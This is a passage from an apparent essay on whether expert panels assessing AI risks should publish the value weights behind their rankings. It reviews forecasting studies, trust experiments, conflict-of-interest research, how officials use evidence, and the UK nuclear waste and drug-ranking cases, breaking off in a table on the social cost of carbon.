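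The dispute over 2100 was about facts, since the probability of a defined event doesn't depend on how bad the event would be. It was large enough to outweigh many differences in values. The concerned group's final estimate was about 167 times the sceptics'. If the two groups agreed about every other risk, a sceptic would have to consider the catastrophe about 167 times as bad as the concerned group did to give it the same priority.

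But weights could differ by that much too. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at 130 times the amount implied by the catastrophe threshold in the 272-expert Delphi study. Nobody asked the forecasters for their own weights, so we can't tell from the project how much those weights differed.

How much the two groups disagreed also depends partly on how much future people count. Their forecasts for the next 1,000 years were fairly similar, though these covered a broader set of harms, including large falls in population and very low well-being. The difference between the groups would look very large to a minister who cares mainly about this century, but might look small to one who gives a death in the year 2800 the same weight as a death today.

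Some of the disagreement was about what counts as good evidence. The concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. These are epistemic values, which a table of moral weights would not show. An AI panel could disclose them by stating how much its estimate relies on theory.

Koçak and colleagues go too far in citing an adversarial collaboration, evidently this one, as independent evidence that moral conflict does not drive the dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute considered four explanations: poor engagement, short-term expectations, long-term expectations and worldviews. It did not test for moral differences, and it left open whether motives unrelated to evidence had influenced people's beliefs.

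Unlike moral disagreements, factual ones can be checked against what happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months by more than AI experts had. This counts somewhat against the sceptics of 2023, most of whom were superforecasters. But faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI systems will develop goals that endanger people, which was another main point in dispute.

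### Later results from the expert panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a three-year panel that regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how quickly these would come.

The panel's survey of May and June 2026 shows how much that disagreement matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

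Suppose two experts accept both of those figures and, for simplicity, consider no other scenario. One gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it an 80% chance. Their overall estimates are

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%.

The second expert's estimate is three times the first's, even though they may have the same values and agree about how dangerous each kind of progress would be. Publishing their weights would not help explain the difference.

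The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, when no scenario was specified, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. These figures are far below the concerned group's 20% in 2023, but the definitions, dates and participants differ, so the gap doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

Respondents to the 2026 survey also estimated the chance of a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Treating those two losses as equivalent implies a price of $2 billion per death, 20,000 times the rate at the Delphi study's threshold for a catastrophe. An expert can answer honestly under either definition without accepting the rate it implies, so readers cannot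 infer from even very good probabilities how the experts themselves would weigh lives against money.

### Studies that measure values

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) come closer to measuring weights in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about possible effects of AI, such as creating many jobs or treating humans as a threat. Each person rated 15 of 71 scenarios for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and whether the development would be good or bad overall. Brauner and colleagues then used regression to estimate how strongly the risk and usefulness ratings were related to the overall rating.

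Experts gave benefit about 3.2 times as much weight as risk, while the public gave it about twice as much. On these estimates, a rise of about 6 points in perceived benefit would offset a 20-point rise in perceived risk for an expert, compared with about 10 points for a member of the public. The public also rated the risks themselves higher than the experts did. Both facts and weights therefore seem to matter in disputes between the two groups.

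The estimates come from comparing people's average ratings, so they don't show the trade-off any individual would make or whether experts disagree with one another over values. Risk and benefit explained 82% of the variation in the public's verdicts but only 55% in the experts'. Experts might vary more than the public in how they weigh the two, or they might consider things the survey left out.

Brauner and colleagues cite similar findings from other fields. A 2007 study of nanotechnology, with 375 laypeople and 46 experts, found that the two groups differed in their value judgements as well as their knowledge. Research in the 1990s on nuclear waste linked perceived risk more closely to attitudes and moral values than to knowledge. These studies make it plausible that values affect judgements about AI risk, but they too mainly compare experts with laypeople.

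For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, who rated four risks, including human extinction and the erosion of people's skills. Technical, social and governance researchers rated the level of risk similarly, although governance researchers considered the risks more imminent. The three groups disagreed more about evidence. Technical researchers had a weaker preference than social researchers for studies with human participants over methods such as automated tests.

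The agreement about risk is less informative than it looks because Bo and colleagues defined the level of risk as likelihood times severity. One researcher might give extinction a 10% chance and a severity of 90, while another gives it a 30% chance and a severity of 30. Both would rate the risk at 9, despite disagreeing about the facts and about how bad extinction would be. Each of the three groups also had only 25 to 32 people, so the survey could easily have missed moderate differences between them.

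*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) measured values more directly. About 125 researchers who work on aligning AI with human intentions answered questions about their personalities, moral outlook and views on AI. Berg later reported that their score for liberty on a standard questionnaire about moral concerns best predicted whether they supported pausing AI development.

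This connects values to a policy preference rather than a risk rating. Someone who values liberty highly might oppose a pause even if they think AI is very dangerous. Berg's analysis used only personality and values as predictors, so it can't show whether the researchers' probability estimates would have predicted their answers better.

### How to find out

Researchers could answer the question by asking experts for probabilities and weights separately, then swapping one of the two sets between experts. Each event would need an exact definition, so that all the experts had a disaster of the same size in mind. One event might be an AI-assisted epidemic that kills 100,000 people within five years, and another a campaign of AI-generated fakes that reverses the result of a national election.

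Experts would first estimate the probability of each event. Some weeks later, they would say how many stolen elections would be as bad as one epidemic. Suppose their answers were:

| | Chance of epidemic | Chance of stolen election | Stolen elections as bad as one epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2% | 20% | 50 |
| Expert B | 0.1% | 40% | 20 |

For expert A, the epidemic's expected harm is 2% × 50 / 20%, or 5 times that of the stolen election. For expert B, it is 0.1% × 20 / 40%, or 0.05 times. A would therefore put the epidemic first and B the election. The researchers would then calculate the same ratio with each expert's probabilities and the other's weights:

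| | A's weights | B's weights |
|---|---|---|
| A's probabilities | 5 (epidemic first) | 2 (epidemic first) |
| B's probabilities | 0.125 (election first) | 0.05 (election first) |

Swapping the experts' probabilities reverses both rankings, but swapping their weights changes neither. The experts' ratios differ by a factor of 100, which is a factor of 40 from the probabilities multiplied by 2.5 from the weights. On a logarithmic scale, the probabilities account for about 80% of the disagreement. With a longer list of risks, researchers could count how many pairs change order after each swap (24 risks would give 276 pairs).

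This calculation would show what separates the experts but not what would change their minds. To test that, researchers could randomly divide the experts into three groups. Each expert in the first group would see the probabilities of a colleague they disagree with and the reasons for them. Those in the second would see such a colleague's weights and reasons, and those in the third would see nothing new. All three groups would then rank the risks again. The experience of 2023 suggests that seeing someone else's probabilities may not persuade many people, even after weeks of discussion.

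The Forecasting Research Institute could do much of this cheaply by adding questions about weights to its existing panel. The main difficulty is that experts may overestimate the probability of the harms they care about most, which would make a disagreement over values look like one over facts. Asking for forecasts that can be checked within a year or two would help detect this. If experts who give elections the most weight repeatedly predict more election interference than occurs, their values are probably influencing their probability estimates.

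## Experiments on how readers and officials respond to disclosure

Philosophers disagree about whether disclosing values would inform readers or put them off, and experiments can help to settle this. Experiments need to measure understanding, trust, stated choices and decisions at work separately, because disclosure may affect one without affecting another. Readers may understand an assessor's values without trusting the assessor, or trust the assessor without changing their choice. Officials may choose one option in a survey and another at work. The experiments on values have mostly measured trust, and have mostly asked members of the public about subjects such as chemicals and climate change, not officials about AI.

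### A scientist who states values before a finding

In *Values in environmental research*, Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) showed 494 Americans the last slide of a talk on bisphenol A, a disputed chemical in plastics, by a fictional scientist, Dr Riley Spence. In some versions of the slide, Spence began by calling economic growth a top national priority. In others Spence said this about public health, and in the rest Spence mentioned no values. Spence then concluded either that the chemical harms people or that it doesn't. The participants, recruited through a website for small paid tasks, rated their trust in Spence from 1 to 7, including their trust that Spence would report all sides of the research fairly to Congress.

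On average, trust was 0.89 points lower when Spence disclosed a preference for economic growth, and 0.46 points lower when Spence disclosed a preference for public health. The effect depended on Spence's conclusion and on which goal the reader preferred:

| Reader prefers | Spence's conclusion | Number of readers | Effect of disclosing economic growth | Effect of disclosing public health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
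| Economic growth | No harm | 90 | −1.01† | −0.47 |
| Economic growth | Harm | 94 | +0.10 | −0.42 |
| Public health | No harm | 165 | −1.64† | −0.19 |
| Public health | Harm | 143 | −0.67† | −0.92† |

† Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Disclosure did not significantly raise trust in any group, even among readers who shared Spence's values. Trust fell significantly in three of the four cases where the conclusion matched the stated value, but in only one of the four where the conclusion went against that value. When the two matched, readers may have suspected that Spence's values had influenced the conclusion.

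This could be a problem for an AI panel that publishes its weights, because any weighted ranking matches the values behind it.

In a second experiment, with 482 people, Spence recommended either stronger or weaker regulation of the chemical. Disclosing a preference for growth again reduced trust, by 1.05 points, but disclosing a preference for public health had no significant effect overall. Readers may find it more acceptable for a scientist to mention values when recommending a policy than when reporting a finding. If so, they may be less accepting of value disclosures from the international AI panels, which have promised not to make recommendations.

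Elliott and colleagues call their results exploratory. Their participants were younger and more liberal than Americans in general, and some of the subgroups were small.

Hicks and Lobato (2022), in *Values disclosures and trust in science*, repeated the first experiment with 988 Americans in October 2021. Spence's average trustworthiness score was 4.94 with a disclosure and 5.05 without one. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the data are compatible with disclosure having any effect from a fall of about 0.3 points to a very slight rise.

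Spence scored about 0.6 points higher on trust after disclosing a preference for public health than after disclosing a preference for growth. Together with the average, this difference implies that disclosing the public health preference raised trust by very roughly 0.2 points and disclosing the growth preference lowered it by very roughly 0.4. Whether readers shared Spence's values made no significant difference once Hicks and Lobato accounted for which value Spence had stated.

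In both experiments, readers trusted Spence much more for finding harm than for finding none (5.47 versus 4.48 in the replication). The conclusion affected trust about eight times as much as the presence of a disclosure did.

Hicks and Lobato also reanalysed the 2017 data with their own method. The penalty for disclosure remained, but the effect of shared values was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that the pandemic may have accustomed people to scientists who speak up for public health. That is plausible, but they also used a different recruitment website and questionnaire from the 2017 study, so we can't tell from the experiments what caused the change. Both samples leaned left, and the replication had 574 liberals and 248 conservatives.

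Neither experiment tested the disclosure that would be most useful in an AI risk assessment. Spence's readers learned what Spence cared about, but not how it had affected the finding or what Spence would have concluded with different values. Schroeder thinks it is rational to trust a study less in this situation. A panel that published its weights and a reversal point would give readers the missing information, and they might react differently.

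### How agreement affects trust

Several other experiments suggest that people judge experts largely by whether they agree with them. For *The Communication of Value Judgements and its Effects on Climate Scientists’ Perceived Trustworthiness*, Cologna and colleagues (2022) wrote two messages from a fictional Swiss professor. One described a higher carbon tax as an effective way to limit climate change. The other called the internationally agreed climate goals inadequate and urged the government to go further. Defenders of the value-free ideal would object much more to the second message, because it challenges goals that governments have already agreed.

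Among 367 members of the public who each read one of the two messages, the professor's average trustworthiness score was 4.35 out of 6 for the first and 4.22 for the second, which is not a significant difference. A second study, with 819 people, also found no difference. In both studies, people who already supported the policy trusted the professor much more.

This is only partly reassuring for experts who want to state their values. Cologna and colleagues point out that most Swiss people already wanted more action on climate change, so the professor was expressing a popular view. An AI panel that gave privacy more weight than security could not assume that most people shared its view. Cologna and colleagues also suggest testing policymakers, who may react differently.

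A disclosure can leave average trust unchanged because it moves two groups in opposite directions. In *When research is me-search*, some participants learned that a scientist who studied veganism was personally affected by the topic. Trust did not change overall, but it rose among people who viewed veganism favourably and fell among those who didn't. A trial of disclosing the weights in AI risk assessments could miss the same pattern if it reported only the average.

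In one experiment in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise*, 1,776 Americans read about a researcher who had written a book on abortion. Agreeing with the researcher about abortion affected their trust more than twice as much as the researcher's expertise did. *Public perception of scientists* found that Americans generally preferred politically neutral scientists as local advisers, although supporters of each party also tended to favour scientists from their own side.

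The loss of trust can also spread to people who disclosed nothing. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* examined the effect of telling people that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who were told this trusted the journal less, and they also trusted American scientists in general slightly less. Biden supporters' trust in scientists did not change significantly.

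Abortion and presidential elections are extreme cases. Readers can't infer anyone's political party from a weight of 0.7 for physical harm, but they could if parties take opposite sides on which AI risks to put first. A panel would be safer publishing its weights before that happens.

Higher trust doesn't necessarily lead to different choices. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 Dutch people a text about replacing garden tiles with plants. Some read a neutral version, and others read one in which the scientist urged everyone to remove their tiles. Readers found the scientist who took a position more credible, especially as someone who cares about society, but were no more likely to feel called to act. Garden tiles are not very controversial, so the gain in credibility may not extend to AI. The gap between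 trust and action is more relevant to AI risk assessments, because an expert panel could also gain a minister's respect without affecting the budget.

In *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors*, American adults read a medical scientist's account of the values behind developing AI for diagnosis. Those who identified more with the scientist tended to hold beliefs closer to those in the story. This correlation doesn't show that stating the values changed anyone's mind. A developer's hopes for a useful tool also have little in common with a panel's ranking of dangers.

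Experts also worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally don't trust scientists less for giving a numerical range instead of a single figure. Very wide ranges may be an exception. In one experiment, people trusted scientists less after reading a wide range of projected COVID-19 deaths than after reading a single number. An AI panel could probably publish a range of 12–18% without losing trust, but might lose some by publishing 2–40%, even if that range reflected its real uncertainty.

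### Declared interests and biased advice

Disclosure can affect experts as well as readers. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied the disclosure of conflicts of interest in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the detailed results. The researchers divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed its value.

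Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimators were accurate, but the others earned more when the estimators guessed too high. In one group, a note in large type told estimators about this conflict of interest. The jars contained $18.16 on average.

| Average | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
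| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimators knew about the conflict of interest. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may feel morally free to mislead someone who has been warned, and that they may also exaggerate to offset how much they expect the estimator to discount their advice.

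Estimators discounted the advice more after the disclosure, but not enough to offset the increase in the suggestions. The suggestions rose by $4, while the average gap between the suggestion and the guess grew by about $2.50.

The evidence that disclosure worsened the advice is stronger than the evidence that it cost estimators money, because the drop in their earnings fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Estimators tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved them closer to the truth. Their average guess after a disclosure was almost exactly right, although their individual guesses were further off.

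Cain describes a second experiment that avoided this problem by using local house prices, which people judged more accurately. It had 261 participants, and each adviser wrote out the disclosure by hand. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $236,000, and those who disclosed their conflict suggested about $255,000.

Later experiments by other researchers were more favourable to disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review studies in which disclosure reduced bias when advisers could gain a reputation, when listeners could punish bad advice or when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first. They argue that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to identify. For example, some advisers gave figures outside the narrow range in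 which they knew the true value lay, and feedback then exposed them. In medicine, a biased doctor can usually believe and defend their advice.

Cain has an obvious reason to defend the earlier results, but the criticism is especially relevant to AI. A panel that exaggerates the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 won't get feedback for decades, and even then one outcome would be weak evidence of whether the probability was right. AI risk assessment therefore mostly lacks the conditions that made disclosure work in the later experiments.

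Readers may also find it hard to ignore a number they have seen. Cain reports an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the figure came from a person trying to push their answer up, or down. The figures strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. Similarly, a minister who has read that X ranks first may still treat X as the default after learning that other weights would reverse the order.

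### Why values may not behave like interests

Disclosed weights should be easier to correct for than disclosed payments. The estimators could guess that the advice was too high but had no way to tell by how much. A minister who sees a weight of 0.7 can replace it with 0.5 and calculate exactly how the result changes.

Disclosure should also have a weaker moral effect on panel members. Advisers in the coin experiment made money from other people's mistakes, and disclosing this may have eased their conscience. A panel member who cares most about preventing deaths gains nothing from a minister's mistake and probably believes the advice is good.

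Strategic exaggeration is a more serious danger. Suppose a panel member wants risk X from the earlier example to come first but expects ministers to replace the panel's weights with equal ones, which would put Y ahead by 52.5 to 50. The panel member could restore X's lead by raising its score for physical harm from 80 to 86, which would bring its total to 53. Nobody could easily prove that a six-point increase was dishonest, and the panel member might not recognise it as an exaggeration.

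Panels could reduce this danger by finalising the scores before anyone chooses the weights, or by having different people do the scoring and the weighting. Neither would remove unconscious bias. If a member's concern about loss of control has already raised the score for that risk, a minister who changes the weights will still be using a biased score.

Disclosure can also make people feel obliged to follow advice, because refusing would look like distrust. Cain and Banker cite experiments that found this effect, and the pressure weakened when people could decide away from the adviser. A minister who reads a report privately should feel little of this pressure, but an official who negotiates with panel members in person might feel more.

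The coin experiment gives good reason to monitor how disclosure affects the scores, but it is a poor basis for predicting how readers will use published weights.

### How officials update on evidence

Unlike the people in most of these experiments, officials read about policy for a living, have staff, and may have to defend their choices. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to study how officials, other policy professionals and researchers respond to evidence about development programmes. At the start, the officials were more optimistic about the programmes than the others and more certain, even though they reported knowing less about them.

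When participants saw study results, they changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad news. They were also fairly insensitive to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how precise a study's estimate is.

An example shows why this matters. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 4 points to represent their uncertainty. A study then finds an increase of only 4 points. Under the standard formula for combining the two, the study should get a weight of

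4² / (4² + s²),

where s is the study's standard error. If s is 2 points, the study gets a weight of 0.8 and the official should now expect an increase of 10 − 0.8 × 6 = 5.2 points. If s is 8 points, the weight is only 0.2 and the official should expect 8.8 points. An official who ignored the confidence interval would arrive at the same figure in both cases.

Officials with this habit would treat an AI panel's estimate of 15% the same way whether the range around it was 13–18% or 2–40%. They might also overlook the range around a reversal point. A panel that publishes such ranges should therefore explain in words what they mean for the decision, for example that a better study could easily put Y first.

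It is harder to predict how the preference for good news would affect AI policy. An official who hopes AI will help the economy might respond more to a reassuring study than to an alarming one. But an official who runs a safety programme might prefer the alarming one, because it would justify the programme's budget.

Officials also care about who recommends a policy. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and Kc asked policymakers to choose between hypothetical programmes. The policymakers were willing to accept a programme whose estimated effect on enrolment was 5 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it. According to a World Bank presentation on the study, the sample was 156 policy professionals from five workshops, including bank staff and government officials.

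If officials treat advice about AI similarly, a recommendation from a trusted national adviser could outweigh an international panel's ranking, whether or not the panel discloses its weights. However, the experiment measured stated choices, and officials might rely less on a local expert for a technical subject in which their country has few experts.

Other research suggests that officials notice some features of evidence and ignore others. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials preferred large studies and studies from places like their own, but did not prefer experiments to observational research. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay for the results of evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they learned the results. They valued larger studies more, but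 did not distinguish between research from rich and poor countries.

This suggests that officials can use a number if its meaning is obvious, as with sample size. A weight of 0.7 is less obvious, because the official has to know what the scores measure and what would happen at 0.5. Reporting the reversal point, the weight at which the conclusion would change, leaves the official less to work out.

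In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues informed mayors about research to test whether it changes policy. *Training Policy Makers in Econometrics* cites their work as evidence that policymakers respond to findings about causes. It adds that policymakers are unlikely to distinguish between types of evidence or to change their policy choices in response to new evidence, and that several studies have found them very reluctant to revise their beliefs. Publishing weights may therefore have the least effect on officials who have already chosen a policy.

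### The trial that would test public weights

None of these experiments compared policymakers' responses to an AI risk assessment with and without its weights. Some experiments examined values and others included officials, but none did both. A trial that did could show whether disclosure helps officials act on their own priorities.

Researchers would first need to know what those priorities are. Several weeks before the trial, they could show each official pairs of hypothetical programmes, one that prevents more physical harm and one that prevents more political harm, and ask the official to choose one from each pair. The same method revealed the value of a local expert's recommendation, and here it would give the approximate weight each official places on the two kinds of harm.

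The officials would then read a short assessment of risks X and Y. The researchers would randomly give each of them one of three versions:

| Version | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Ranking only | X comes first, with a summary of the evidence |
| Ranking and weights | The same, plus weights of 0.7 for physical harm and 0.3 for political harm |
| Ranking, weights and reversal point | The same, plus a sentence explaining that Y comes first if physical harm has a weight below about 0.52 |

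All three versions should be the same length. In the first Swiss study, the more controversial message was 28 words longer than the other, which made it harder to separate the effect of content from that of length. The researchers could lengthen the shorter versions with neutral details about how the panel met.

The most informative officials are those whose own weights conflict with the panel's ranking. For example, an official who gives physical harm a weight of 0.4 would score X at 44 and Y at 57, and so should put Y first. If this official saw only the panel's ranking, they might fund X by mistake. If disclosure works, more officials like this one should choose Y after seeing the weights, and more still after seeing the reversal point.

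Other officials would have weights that support the panel's ranking, so disclosure should not change their choices. If many of them abandon X after seeing the panel's weights, disclosure has made them doubt a ranking that fits their own values. That would support John's argument that openness can undermine trust for bad reasons. The researchers should also run the trial with weights that put Y first, so that the results don't depend on which risk the panel favours.

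Each of the four outcomes needs its own measure:

| Outcome | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Which risk would come first if both harms counted equally? |
| Trust | Does the official accept the panel's probability estimates, which don't depend on the weights? |
| Stated choice | How would the official divide a fixed budget between X and Y? |
| Actual decision | What does the official's department fund, buy or regulate over the following year? |

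The question about understanding should have a correct answer, because people may wrongly believe they have understood a score. The trust question measures whether officials accept a claim, which Hicks and Lobato consider closer to real trust than ratings of a scientist's character.

The researchers should also measure the officials' own weights again at the end. Suppose the average official started with a weight of 0.5 for physical harm and finished at 0.6 after reading that the panel used 0.7. Disclosure would then have shifted the officials' own values as well as informing them of the panel's. This could be reasonable if the panel gave good arguments for its weight, but if it gave only the number, the officials would be anchoring on it.

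The main practical difficulty is finding enough officials. Suppose that, without disclosure, half of the officials whose weights conflict with the ranking would choose in line with their own values. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%, the researchers would need about 170 such officials for each version, or 510 in total. With 156 officials split between two versions, they could reliably detect only a rise of at least about 21 percentage points. Asking each official about several pairs of risks would help, but less than recruiting more officials, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

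The researchers could recruit participants at meetings such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as Vivalt and colleagues did at development workshops. That would be enough to study participants' understanding, trust and stated choices.

Actual decisions are harder to study, because there are few national governments and each makes few major decisions about AI. Officials in the same ministry also talk to one another, so one who had seen the weights could pass them on to a colleague who was not supposed to see them. Local governments would be more suitable, since many of them buy AI systems for services such as policing and welfare. Researchers could give everyone in a municipality the same version of an assessment, and then compare purchases between municipalities that received different versions.

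Such a trial would test a different kind of decision from the ones the international panels hope to inform. A city choosing software may care about discrimination and cost, while a national government may be deciding whether to restrict a powerful model. A short trial would also leave out political opponents who use the published weights to attack the panel. A change in what cities bought after disclosure would be good evidence that officials can use weights, but it would not show how a government would respond to such attacks.

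## What governments did when the weights were public

Nobody has run such a trial, but governments have made decisions after experts or officials published their weights. Three cases concern nuclear waste in Britain, drugs in Britain, and carbon emissions in the United States. None involves AI, and they differ in who chose the weights and how much depended on them.

| | Nuclear waste, 2006 | Drug harms, 2010 | Social cost of carbon, 2010–2026 |
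|---|---|---|---|
| Who scored | Specialists in workshops | A committee of drug specialists | Climate and economic modellers |
| Who weighted | Committee members, after consulting the public | The same specialists | Government officials |
| What they published | Scores, weights, sensitivity tests and a dissent | Scores, weights and subtotals | Estimates at several discount rates |
| Would other weights change the result? | Seldom, except for uranium | Only if they were very different | Often |
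| What the government did | Adopted the main recommendation | Did not reorder its drug classes | Changed the rates, then told agencies to stop using a money value |

### Nuclear waste in Britain

By 2003, British governments had spent about three decades looking for a permanent way to manage the country's most radioactive waste. Their latest attempt, an underground laboratory at Sellafield in north-west England, had failed in 1997 after a long public inquiry. The government then appointed the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) and asked it for a solution that would protect people and inspire public confidence. CoRWM's *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006) sets out how the committee reached its answer.

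Specialists scored 14 options, including several kinds of store and several kinds of underground disposal, on 27 detailed criteria. According to Nuclear Engineering International, nearly 200 experts advised the committee. Its members then chose the weights at a public meeting. They had already heard from four citizens' panels, 15 schools and several thousand people in discussion groups.

The members used swing weighting, in which the weight of each criterion depends on how much the difference between the best and worst options matters. If every option would create between 900 and 1,000 jobs, even someone who cares a great deal about jobs should give them little weight, because the choice of option hardly affects them. This helps explain why social and economic effects received only 0.9% of the total weight, and CoRWM warned readers not to conclude that they were unimportant. An AI panel that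 published swing weights would need to give the same warning, because a minister could otherwise interpret a low weight on privacy as indifference to it.

The committee also tested weights that reflected the concerns of environmental groups:

| Criterion | Committee's weight | Environmental groups' test |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety in the first 300 years | 23.3% | 15.6% |
| Security | 23.3% | 15.6% |
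| Burden on future generations | 16.0% | 10.7% |
| Flexibility | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| Worker safety | 7.7% | 5.2% |
| Environment | 7.1% | 15.6% |
| Ease of implementation | 4.0% | 10.7% |
| Local amenity | 1.7% | 10.7% |
| Social and economic effects | 0.9% | 0.6% |

For high-level waste, the most radioactive kind, underground disposal scored higher than storage under the committee's weights. It also came first in the environmental groups' test, which changed the weights and lowered some of disposal's scores. One storage option came extremely close in that test.

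The committee also published that storage would come first only if flexibility's share of the total weight rose from 16% to about 35%. If the other weights shrank in proportion, flexibility would then count for nearly twice as much as public safety in the first 300 years. The ranking for uranium was easier to reverse, because uranium is less hazardous and could be useful as fuel. Small changes in the weights for flexibility and the burden on future generations would have put underground storage first.

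These tests did not cover safety after 300 years, which is central to the arguments both for and against underground disposal. The model stopped there because the committee doubted that anyone could rely on stores for longer. The members discussed later safety separately. All of them endorsed the draft recommendations, but one recorded a "fundamental concern" that nobody had sufficiently demonstrated the long-term safety of disposal. Publishing the weights could not have resolved that disagreement, because none of them applied to long-term safety.

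Publishing the scores helped the committee members find another value judgement. For high-level waste, the model ranked a repository that would stay open for centuries slightly above one that would close early. Specialists had given the open repository a high score for flexibility because people could retrieve the waste. Most members thought nobody ever would, and with a low flexibility score, the early closure option ranked higher. The members could not agree on which design to recommend, so they held another public consultation on the question.

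Outsiders could also check the scores. The Royal Society's *Waste management options* found them generally reasonable but questioned whether the summary gave enough information for a sound judgement.

The government later planned to store the waste until an underground site was ready. According to World Nuclear News' *CoRWM returns for site selection process*, the committee had recommended this strategy in 2006. The published weights probably did not determine that choice. Most members also preferred disposal for high-level waste when they compared the options as a whole without a formula, though they had already seen the model's results. Disclosure may have done more to make the decision acceptable. Most people who responded to the draft recommendations supported them, but environmental groups mostly still opposed underground disposal as the final step.

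### The 2010 drug ranking

Lawrence Phillips, the decision analyst who guided the nuclear committee's weighting, later worked with David Nutt and Leslie King on *Drug harms in the UK*, a 2010 ranking of drugs by harm. Its audience was much less receptive than the nuclear committee's. Nutt had chaired the government's advisory council on drugs until 2009, when the home secretary dismissed him after he publicly compared the harms of alcohol and illegal drugs. He then founded an independent committee, which produced the ranking even though the government had not asked for it.

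The specialists scored the drugs and weighted the 16 criteria at the same one-day meeting, so although readers could see the weights, they could not rule out that the specialists' values had also influenced the scores.

Alcohol came first with 72 points, followed by heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. The subtotals show how far the weights would have to change for crack to overtake alcohol. Alcohol had 26 points for harm to users and 46 for harm to others, while crack had 37 and 17. If a reader multiplies the points for harm to users by k, crack comes first when

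37k + 17 > 26k + 46,

or when k is above about 2.6. Someone would therefore have to give harm to users more than two and a half times the relative importance that the committee gave it. Most people who disagree with the committee's weights should still accept that alcohol comes first, provided they accept the scores.

Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, objected to using such a ranking to decide drug law, whatever its weights. Alcohol does so much harm partly because it is legal and so many people drink it. A minister considering reclassifying a drug needs to know how much harm a different law would cause or prevent, and a ranking of present harm does not provide that.

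A ranking of AI risks has the same limitation. In the earlier example, risk X scored 62 and risk Y scored 43.5 under the panel's weights. If the available safeguards would reduce X by 1% and Y by 30%, they would lower X's score by 0.62 points and Y's by about 13. A minister who can fund only one should fund the safeguard for Y, even though X ranks first and the minister agrees with every weight.

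The British government did not reorganise its drug classes to match the ranking. Ecstasy and LSD ranked near the bottom but stayed in Class A, the most strictly controlled group, and alcohol remained outside the classification. No law required ministers to use the ranking, so they could set it aside without proposing different weights. Publishing the weights let readers check the committee's reasoning, but there is little sign that it changed the decision or made the weights the main subject of the political dispute.

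### The social cost of carbon

In the United States, by contrast, officials have repeatedly argued over a published weight. The social cost of carbon is the money value of the harm caused by emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. Agencies have used it to estimate the benefits of rules that cut emissions. Much of the harm will occur far in the future, so analysts apply a discount rate, which reduces the value of future harm for each year of delay. At a constant rate r, harm worth D in t years counts today as

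D / (1 + r)^t.

The US Environmental Protection Agency published new estimates in its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (EPA 2023). The table gives them in 2020 dollars, with a simple example of how the discount rate affects them. The example only approximates the agency's method, because the agency's rates change over time.

| Starting discount rate | Value today of $1,000 of harm in 100 years | Cost per ton emitted in 2020 | Cost per ton emitted in 2030 |
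|---|---|---|---|
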